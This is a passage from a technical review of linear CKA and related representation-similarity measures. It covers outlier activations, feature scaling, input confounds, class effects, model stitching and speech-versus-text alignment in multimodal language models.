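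Nguyen and colleagues then left out the 10% of test images with the largest values and recomputed the scores. The block disappeared in all three networks they checked, and in one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. The layers had looked alike because they all responded strongly to the same few images.

The same images lower the similarity between networks. One network's main direction separates images with blue backgrounds from the rest, while the other's separates those with white backgrounds, so the two blocks have little similarity. Training methods that weakened the blocks also made separately trained networks more alike. A dominant group of inputs can therefore make the layers of one network look too similar and two networks look too different.

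Recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs is an easy way to check their influence. A researcher comparing two models should drop the extreme inputs of either model from both matrices, since the models may have different ones. In Duan's ECG audit, 1% of the test set is 33 recordings. If 33 recordings accounted for 90% of a model's variance along one direction and harmonisation left their representations unchanged, linear CKA would stay above 0.99 even if the representations of all the others changed completely. A small group of recordings that moved a long way could also lower the score, which could partly explain ST-MEM's 0.770.

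### Extreme activations in language models

Language models can have much larger outliers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations, extreme values in a few features for a few tokens. These tokens have nearly constant representations that persist from layer to layer. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the extreme values mostly at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in early layers, persist through the middle ones and shrink in the final layers.

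The size of the outlier values depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models without such values needed hundreds of directions to account for as much.

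Suppose a matrix has 1,000 rows, one per token, and ten of those tokens are each the first in a text. If the vectors for these ten point the same way and are 100 times as long as the others, they account for about 99% of the variance. Two models that share only this pattern would have a linear CKA above 0.999.

Averaging the tokens of each text reduces the problem, but can make the result depend on text length. Each average includes one start token, and centring removes its contribution if the texts are equally long. When lengths differ, a start-token value of 8,000 adds 160 to the average of a 50-token text and 80 to that of a 100-token text. The direction of greatest variance may then mostly reflect differences in length.

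There is good evidence that massive activations shape the geometry of the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that middle-layer representations are no longer concentrated in a few directions after blocking the step that creates these activations. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compares neighbouring layers in two LLaMA-2 chat models and finds that changes in linear CKA with depth closely follow the similarity of the layers' top three directions, but not that of their top ten.

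Other measurements suggest a milder problem. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the feature with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average, and the top five together held about 19%. A feature with 9% of the variance can still account for about half of the weight in the score if it is uncorrelated with the rest and the rest have an effective dimension of 100.

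The usual remedy is to leave out tokens that mark the start or end of a sequence. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects an earlier version that had kept them. Leaving them out barely affected one of its analyses but raised its estimates of effective dimension. But in Inkling-Small, Harwath and colleagues found that the boundary tokens revealed where the model combines text, images and sound, so it is safer to report scores both with and without them.

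### Features with unequal scales

Features can also differ in scale across all inputs, even without outliers. In *Towards Consistent Geospatial Representations*, Ouaknine and Rolnick (2026) compared five models of satellite images on 11 datasets. They found that the variances of the models' features were very uneven, so they also computed a standardised version of linear CKA, which first rescales every feature to unit variance.

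This can change a score completely. The next table shows two cases for a pair of models with 100 uncorrelated features each, assuming a large number of inputs. In each model, one feature has 100 times the variance of any other.

| What the models share | Linear CKA | Standardised CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the feature with large variance | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Only the other 99 features | 0.01 | 0.99 |

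In Ouaknine and Rolnick's data, the average standardised scores ranged from 0.26 between the models Scale-MAE and DOFA to 0.83 between CROMA and TerraMind-L. These scores measure how far the models agree when every feature counts equally, including features that hardly vary and may be mostly noise, so they are not simply corrected versions of the ordinary scores. A high score did not reliably mean that combining two models was pointless. On a dataset of floods, combining the models helped about equally for pairs with scores of 0.36 and 0.70.

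Standardising also has the drawback of making CKA sensitive to rotation. If the four-input example is rotated by 45 degrees, its two features have equal variance, so standardising does not change the relative distances between the points. In the unrotated version, standardising stretches the second feature to match the first. The two versions differ only by a rotation, so their ordinary linear CKA is 1, but their standardised CKA is 0.857.

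Standardising works best when a few features have extreme variances. It helps less when many features share a dominant direction, because each of them still carries that direction after rescaling. Removing the direction is more effective in that case. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the direction of greatest variance from each layer, the blocks in their heatmaps became much weaker. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) discusses both remedies for cosine similarity between word vectors, including an earlier suggestion to remove about one direction for every 100 features, which would be seven or eight for the 768 features of an ECG model. Recomputing the score after removing one, two, five and ten directions shows whether any agreement remains outside the dominant ones.

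### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels will usually have similar representations in the early layers of any network. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels and an untrained one. Their early layers had high linear CKA scores, but their filters looked very different, and their features were not equally useful to simple classifiers.

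Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this effect with a regression:

1. Compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the inputs themselves, such as the pixel values of the images.
2. For each network's Gram matrix K, find the number α that makes αK₀ as close to K as possible.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K, leaving the similarities that the inputs do not explain.
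4. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the result, so that it is a valid Gram matrix again, and rescale it.
5. Compute CKA between the two adjusted matrices.

In an example using the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 images, two networks scrambled with random noise had an ordinary CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images. The adjustment lowered these scores to 0.43 and 0.72, respectively. The adjusted scores rank the pairs more sensibly, but with only 20 images, chance probably inflates all four scores.

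In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of trained networks with a baseline of 50 pairs of random ones. In each trained pair, one network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the other on CIFAR-10. In the third and fourth of the networks' eight blocks, ordinary CKA rated none of the trained pairs as significantly more similar than the random pairs, while the adjusted version did so for all 50. In the last four blocks, neither version rated any trained pair as significantly more similar, possibly because the two datasets have different classes and the networks really do differ there.

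The adjustment helps show what the networks add to the similarity already present in their inputs, but it can remove too much if the question is what they represent. For example, two ECG models might both represent the height of the main spike because it matters medically. That height is also visible in the raw signal, so the regression could remove some of this real agreement. The adjustment can also remove too little, because pixel-by-pixel similarity misses some simple resemblances between images.

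### Agreement on categories and on individual images

A test set with many classes can produce a high score in a similar way. Suppose two models place ten classes at the same relative positions, and the differences between classes account for half of each model's variance, spread evenly over nine directions. The other half comes from differences between images of the same class. It lies in other directions, has an effective dimension of 50 and is unrelated in the two models. With enough images, the models' linear CKA is 0.85, but it would be 0 if all the images came from one class.

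*Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper, argues that CKA combines these two kinds of agreement and that category agreement dominates whenever the images span many categories. Its evidence comes from a challenge run by the workshop's organisers (Re-Align, 2026). Entrants could look for either the 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models disagreed most or the 20 models that agreed most on a fixed set of images.

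Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning image set, which consisted entirely of dogs and their wild relatives. The average CKA between models on these images was about 0.45. The entry's explanation is that all competent classifiers separate dogs from cars but organise dogs differently. Some give more weight to texture, for instance, and others to pose and outline.

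This score reflects more than the category restriction. The entry started with 6,250 images and used an optimiser to pick those on which 25 of the models disagreed most, so some of the disagreement comes from that choice. Contrary to the paper's claim, the restriction also did not remove categories entirely. The images included 118 dog breeds that are separate classes in ImageNet, so networks trained on ImageNet had learned to tell them apart. Equal-sized random samples of dog images and mixed images would give a fairer comparison.

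Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that the entrants' optimiser chose mostly small convolutional networks, although the entrants had expected vision transformers to agree most. The chosen networks had an average CKA of 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the challenge's baseline. On the entrants' own two sets of test images, the small networks scored 0.68 and 0.65, while an all-transformer group scored 0.49 and 0.39.

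*Dogs aren't Cars* concludes that small models are alike because they lack the capacity to learn more than the categories that every competent classifier learns. This is plausible, but the challenge did not test it on otherwise identical networks of different sizes. The chosen set also included VGG-11, an older network with more than 130 million parameters. Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* describes a rival entry that scored 0.729 and attributes that score to similar architecture rather than low capacity.

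Kornblith and colleagues had found that CKA within single classes was about as high as CKA over all classes. The two results may be compatible, since Kornblith and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, while the challenge compared different architectures. Copies of one architecture may represent the differences between individual dogs similarly, even if a transformer and a convolutional network do not.

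A researcher can separate agreement within classes from agreement on how the classes differ by subtracting each class's mean activation from the activations for its inputs before computing CKA, or by computing CKA for each class and averaging the scores. The second method uses fewer inputs per score, so it needs the debiased version. In an ECG study where the classes are diagnoses, a high score across all recordings and a low one among healthy patients would mean that two models agree mainly on who is ill, or on which illness they have.

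### From one dataset to another

Since the score depends on the test set, two models may look alike on one dataset and different on another. To measure how often this happens, Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets. For every two datasets, they then correlated the two lists of scores.

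The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So if one pair of models is more alike than another on one dataset, it will usually be more alike on others too. The scores themselves are less consistent across datasets than this ordering, especially those in the middle of the range. Some datasets, including photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images, correlated poorly with nearly all the rest.

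How consistent the similarities between models were across datasets depended more on the training objective than on architecture or size. Similarities between self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent. Similarities between a model trained on labels and one trained on images with captions were the least consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models learn particular categories from labels and captions, and that these categories may be of little use on images that do not contain them.

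The dataset also affected whether similar models performed similarly. On datasets covering one kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA scores. Showing that two models are alike in general therefore requires comparing them on several datasets that differ in subject and structure. For ECG models, these could come from different hospitals and include both routine check-ups and emergencies.

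### When the dominant directions deserve their weight

Defenders of linear CKA can reply that the dominant directions are what the models have learned. If a classifier's main task is to separate ten classes, the directions that separate them should count most, and agreement on those directions is not an artefact.

Linear CKA's emphasis on classes is appropriate when the question is about the classes themselves. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) followed an image network as it learned a series of tasks while rehearsing examples from earlier ones. The vectors for individual images changed a lot, but linear CKA between successive versions of the network stayed between 0.87 and 0.97 in its later stages. After 19 further tasks it was still about 0.68 to 0.80. The preserved geometry was mainly the grouping of images by class, which classification depends on.

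The defence is weaker when a direction dominates because of a few inputs. Nguyen and colleagues' networks had learned to respond strongly to blue and white backgrounds, which were real properties of the images. When the researchers penalised any direction that held more than 20% of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall, so the networks had not needed such a strong response to classify images well.

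Massive activations are a harder case because language models seem to need them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the extreme values reappeared inside it. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations work like built-in parameters. That makes them important to how the model operates, but they are nearly the same for every text, so they carry little information about what the model represents about any particular text.

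Whether a direction's weight is appropriate depends on the question as well as the model. If the direction of greatest variance in an ECG model tracks heart rate, its large weight is appropriate for studying whether harmonisation preserves heart rate, but not for studying a rare disorder that barely changes the shape of the waveform.

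## Whether similar representations can do the same work

Researchers often use linear CKA when they want to know about function, meaning whether two representations support the same predictions or whether one could replace the other in a working network. To see how well the score indicates this, they have to measure function separately and check how closely the score follows it.

### Deleted components and new seeds

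Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, set two requirements for a similarity measure. It should be sensitive, reacting to changes that alter behaviour, and specific, ignoring changes that don't. They compared linear CKA with Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 features.

A test of specificity used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in random seed. By linear CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to its own layers 4 or 10. By Procrustes, the same was true only when the layers compared within a model were four or five apart. By projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 was closer to every other layer of its own network than to the other model's layer 7, so changing the seed affected the measured distance more than even large changes in depth did.

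To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components (the perpendicular directions of a representation, ranked by variance) from the last layer, starting with those with the least variance. They recorded how many deletions it took for the measured change to exceed the typical difference between two seeds. They also fitted a readout that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

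| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds a change of seed | Readout accuracy by then (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the damage, the readout had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

CKA drops so late because it squares the variance along each direction, unlike the cosine version of Procrustes. Suppose one component holds 30% of the variance and 70 others hold 1% each. Deleting all 70 leaves linear CKA at 0.96 but lowers Procrustes to 0.55.

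Both tests assume that a change of seed doesn't matter, but sometimes it does. Ding and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on sentences designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Ding and colleagues therefore also checked, for each measure, whether representations further from the best performer in their collection differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

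| What varies | Performance measured | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment readout | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment readout | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Of the three measures, CKA did best when the layers differed in depth and worst when the differences were in weak components or fine-tuning seeds. None of the measures worked well for the antonyms. For image networks tested on corrupted pictures, the correlations were 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes.

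Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes as the most consistent measure, but this advice has not held up well on image networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the tests with two architectures and three datasets. On sensitivity to deleted components, CKA's rank correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 and those of Procrustes from 0.72 to 0.86, and their averages were almost the same. On specificity, which is whether a measure distinguishes depth without being affected by the seed, CKA stayed between 0.86 and 0.99, while Procrustes ranged from about zero to 0.99. CKA's specificity is therefore better established than its sensitivity.

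Most of these tests define function as the accuracy of a newly fitted readout. By this definition, two representations count as functionally the same if their readouts are equally accurate, even if those readouts make mistakes on different inputs.

### Joining two networks

Stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representation:

1. Choose a layer in each of two trained networks, A and B, and freeze all their weights.
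2. Run an input through A up to its chosen layer.
3. Convert the activations with a small fitted map, usually an affine one (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). In a convolutional network, the same map applies at every position in the image.
4. Feed the result into the layers of B that follow its chosen layer, and compare the accuracy of the combined network with B's own.

There are two main ways to fit the map. Direct matching makes A's converted activations as close as possible to B's activations for the same inputs, without using the later layers. Task training adjusts the map by gradient descent so that the combined network gives the right answers, or the answers B would have given.

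In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched together convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights, connecting the early layers of one network (A) to the later layers of another (B). When they trained the connection on the task, the combined ResNet-20 networks were nearly as accurate as the originals at most layers. The lowest accuracy, from stitching just after the first layer, was still 80% of B's. When they instead fitted the connection to match B's activations directly, the combined networks also worked at many layers but failed badly at others.

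They then recorded linear CKA between A's converted activations and B's own while they trained the map. In a ten-layer network, the score fell as the combined network got better. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. The score dropped below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for ordinary stitched pairs of ResNets, and accuracy barely changed. Evidently, the activations passed to the later layers can change a lot in some directions with little effect on accuracy.

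Csiszárik and colleagues also restricted the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Maps trained on the task performed better than those that preserved as much variance as possible. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that weak components can carry useful information.

However, the recordings of CKA during training don't show whether CKA can predict which layers will stitch well, because the CKA between A's original activations and B's doesn't change as the map is trained. A proper test would compare original CKA with stitched accuracy across many pairs of layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some relation, since it uses kernel alignment to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching for models trained with squared error.

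### Unlike representations that stitch well

A flexible map can make two representations look interchangeable when they have little in common. In an early sign of this, *Model Stitching* (2022) found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the stitch fed a late layer's output into a much earlier layer. Balogh and Jelasity then ran a simpler check, based on the expectation that a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer of its network. They trained ten ResNets with eight blocks each and ten vision transformers with twelve blocks each. The table shows how often each method picked the right block, in the same network and in a separately trained one.

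| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Another network, ResNet | Another network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Stitching, task training | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task training, a layer often scored as more similar to a different layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally produces. In most cases, a detector could completely separate the converted activations from normal ones, even though the combined network was highly accurate. The map had produced unusual activations that happened to make B's later layers give the right answer. Direct matching gave high accuracy only when the converted activations looked normal.

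Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* how different two representations can be even when stitching succeeds. They trained one network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They stitched the colour network into the digit network, and trained and tested the stitching map only on the patches. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, although the inputs contained no digits.

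They also replaced the first network with random numbers, grouped into clusters that stood for classes. When they fed these into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was less than 5% if the numbers entered before the first or second block, 97% before the third, and 100% at later points. They also successfully stitched an ImageNet network, with photographs as inputs, into the last stage of a network trained to recognise birdsong.

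Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work because the representations form well-separated clusters. When they added more noise to their artificial clusters, accuracy fell. An affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten destinations, as long as the centres span nine dimensions. So if A separates ten classes cleanly, the map can send each cluster to a place where B gives the desired label, whatever A used to form the clusters.

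Linear CKA has a related weakness, although Smith and colleagues didn't test it. Suppose one model identifies bird species from their songs and another from photographs. If both models place all examples of a species at a single point and all species at equal distances from one another, then matching the recordings and photographs by species gives a linear CKA of 1.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that no affine map works or that training didn't find one that does. Smith and colleagues couldn't stitch a network trained on images with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet network, but the altered-texture network also had much lower accuracy on its own task, which may explain the failure.

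In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) try to fix the problem by also checking which differences between inputs each network ignores. For every training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until A represents the noise and the image almost identically. They train the stitch on these artificial inputs, using B's response to each as the target, and then test it on ordinary images. If B ignores the same differences as A, it responds to each artificial input as it would to the original image, and the stitch learns the right map; otherwise, the stitch learns a wrong one.

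With this procedure, networks trained to rely on different cues looked less alike than before, and networks trained to resist small adversarial changes looked less similar to ordinary ones than earlier stitching studies had suggested. Athanasiadis and colleagues have no objective standard of similarity, so they judge these results by intuitive expectations. The artificial inputs may also be very different from anything B saw in training, so some of the disagreement could come from B responding erratically to them.

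### Six tests in three domains

*ReSi*, the benchmark of 24 measures, tests more kinds of similarity than Ding and colleagues did, across 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two tests check whether less similar models differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three others use groups of models trained differently and check whether models from the same group score as more similar than models from different groups. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how far artificial shortcuts in the inputs give away the label, or how much the training data is augmented. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart.

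The table shows linear CKA's results for one model and dataset from each domain. The rows for accuracy, predictions and layer order show rank correlations. In the other rows, a score of 1 means the measure separates the groups perfectly.

| Test | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
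| Random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Comparing nearest neighbours worked best for images and graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half in every domain but did not rank first in any.

A high rank means only that the other measures did worse. Language was CKA's best domain, but in the BERT example its scores were unrelated to differences in accuracy and did poorly at separating models that used different shortcuts. CKA was best at ordering layers, which doesn't involve the models' answers. Its correlations with individual predictions are more encouraging, at 0.30 to 0.58, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

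Preprocessing also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they first rescale both representations to the same overall size. For BERT models trained on labels with different amounts of randomness, the version without rescaling scored 0.86 and the version with rescaling scored 0.49. The overall size of the activations therefore carried information about how the models had been trained, and linear CKA always discards that size.

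### Telling model families apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether similarity scores could be used to tell families of vision models apart. They compared 35 models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each similarity measure, they calculated d-prime, which is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA had the highest d-prime, at 3.95, followed by soft matching at 3.59, Procrustes at 3.18 and linear regression at 2.33.

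Soft matching pairs individual units. When two layers have the same number of units, it finds the one-to-one pairing that makes their activations match most closely. When the numbers differ, it can split a unit's weight among several units in the other layer.

Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter measures separate families better. The order of the last three measures supports this, since regression allows any linear map, Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, and soft matching allows only pairings of units. But strictness can't fully explain the scores, because RSA ignores rotation, as Procrustes does, and still scored higher than soft matching.

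CKA was not among the four measures tested. RSA is the most similar to it, but RSA was computed by ranking the distances between images, which reduces the influence of a few very large distances, so linear CKA might do better or worse. Separating model families is also a different goal from predicting function, since two families can arrange images differently and still answer equally well.

### The same question as speech and as text

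The most detailed recent test of whether CKA tracks function, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), compares text and sound inputs in four language models that accept both. Each model received the same questions in both forms, drawn from SpeechMMLU, which tests knowledge, and BBH, which tests reasoning. The right answers depended only on the words, so both forms should have produced the same answers. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was with text.

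| Model | Advantage of text, SpeechMMLU | Advantage of text, BBH | Speech–text CKA in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 | Clear band of high scores |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 | Clear band of high scores |
| LLaMA-Omni | About 59 | About 12 | Broad, less specific to layers |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 | No clear band |

For Qwen2.5-Omni, most of the difference on BBH came from puzzles about who is lying, where accuracy fell from 89.6% with text to 52.0% with speech. Mishearing doesn't explain the whole difference, because accuracy on BBH was 67.4% when the model was given a separate program's transcript of the speech, compared with 59.9% when it was given the speech directly.

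Speech takes many more tokens than text, so Hsu and colleagues had to match the rows before computing linear CKA. For each question, they used dynamic time warping, which finds the best match between two sequences while keeping both in order. They computed this alignment from the cosine similarities at one layer and reused it for all other pairs of layers. If several speech tokens matched one text token, they averaged the speech tokens. They computed CKA for each question, with the matched positions as rows, and averaged the scores over the questions.

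In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, early speech layers were unlike any text layer, but similarity rose in the middle of the network. On SpeechMMLU, each middle speech layer was about equally similar to six text layers.

Averaging several speech tokens could have produced some of this similarity by smoothing the sequence. To test this, Hsu and colleagues took 100 questions from each test and paired each text token with only the middle speech token of those matched to it, without averaging or interpolation. They also shuffled the text positions to estimate a chance baseline. For both models and both tests, CKA rose 0.09 to 0.13 more from the early to the middle layers with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one. Smoothing was therefore not responsible for the middle-layer similarity.

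The choice of path may still have contributed, because Hsu and colleagues always picked the path to maximise similarity at a middle layer. This could favour the middle layers in the comparison, and a shuffle doesn't correct for it. A further check avoided matching tokens by using one state per question and treating the 100 questions as rows. The rise in CKA for matched questions minus the rise for mismatched ones was 0.030 and 0.052 on SpeechMMLU, but only 0.008 and −0.003 on BBH. The evidence for alignment between tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model arranges whole questions in the same way.

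Aligned representations of text and speech did not always lead to the same answer. In a separate run of 1,000 BBH questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only from text and 107 only from speech. Hsu and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the activations at each depth to track the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. In the last six layers, the right answer's lead over the wrong one was 0.14 larger with text for the questions answered correctly only from text, and 0.23 larger with speech for those answered correctly only from speech. A larger lead for the successful form is unsurprising, because they grouped the questions by outcome. The result shows at which layers text and speech differ, but doesn't explain the difference.

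The CKA scores are averages over many questions, including ones the model answered correctly in both forms. Alignment might have been weaker on the questions it answered incorrectly when they were spoken. Comparing the CKA scores of the two groups would test more directly whether similar representations go with similar performance.

Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention over more tokens with speech than with text. To test the effect of this spread, Hsu and colleagues concentrated attention in the model's last six layers on fewer speech tokens, without changing the input. The model then separated two coded answers, X and Y, slightly more. But it often changed its answer when they swapped the meanings of X and Y, so the experiment can't show that more concentrated attention makes the model more accurate.

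Making the speech activations more like text didn't help either. Matching their means and standard deviations to those of text at the input layer lowered accuracy on BBH from 62.3% to 46.8%, and doing so at the last layer instead lowered it to 61.2%.

Playing the speech 1.2 times as fast corrected 113 of the 233 answers that had been right with text but wrong with speech. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, so at least 91 other answers must have changed from right to wrong. Faster speech seems to have changed many uncertain answers in both directions rather than fixing a particular fault.

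The comparison between models is less informative about whether alignment matters. Qwen2-Audio had the weakest alignment and the smallest difference between text and speech accuracy on BBH, but the difference was small because the model did badly with both. In a smaller run, it answered only 42% of the questions correctly from text and 49% from speech, although each question had two options. The main evidence against equating alignment with function comes from Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, which had clear alignment in their middle layers and still answered less accurately from speech.

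### What each test can establish

Besides CKA, researchers have four main ways to test whether two representations are the same, and each tests for a different kind of sameness.

| Test | What a success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readout transfer | A fixed readout still works on the new representation | Information about other targets, and whether the network uses what the readout finds |
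| Stitching | B's later layers can work with A's representation after a simple conversion | Whether A and B respond to the same things in the input |
| Intervention | Changing part of the activations has the expected effect on behaviour | Parts that nobody changed, and situations that nobody tested |
| Matching of individual features | Units in the two networks respond alike | Information that one network spreads over several units, and whether the units affect the output |

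Readout transfer requires the features of the two representations to correspond, so it suits comparisons of one network on two versions of its input, as in the tests with fewer EEG electrodes. To use it on two networks, a researcher first has to fit a map from one network's features to the other's, which makes the test a form of stitching.

Interventions can also compare networks. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns a rotation for each network that separates the part of its activations that controls a behaviour from the rest, then swaps that part between networks. Suppose two networks have to count the symbols they see and then respond that many times, and the first has seen five symbols and the second three. If the swapped part carries the count, the second network should now respond five times and the first three times. Stitching usually tests only one direction, and its map can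 use activity in the source network that has no effect on that network's own behaviour. Grant used this method to show that recurrent networks encode numbers differently depending on the counting task, even though all of them had mastered their tasks.

Matching individual features is the strictest test, and separately trained networks often fail it. When Csiszárik and colleagues forced 80–90% of the entries in a direct-matching map to be zero, so that each unit depended on only a few others, stitched accuracy dropped sharply. It dropped less when they trained the sparse maps on the task.

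The tests can give different results even for simple networks. The two networks described earlier, with a linear CKA of 0.6, both output p + 2q. A has three units for p and one for q, and B has the reverse. Stitching works perfectly, and swapping the value of p between them has exactly the expected effect. But a one-to-one pairing can match only two of the four units in each network, and it pairs the other two copies of p in A with copies of q in B.
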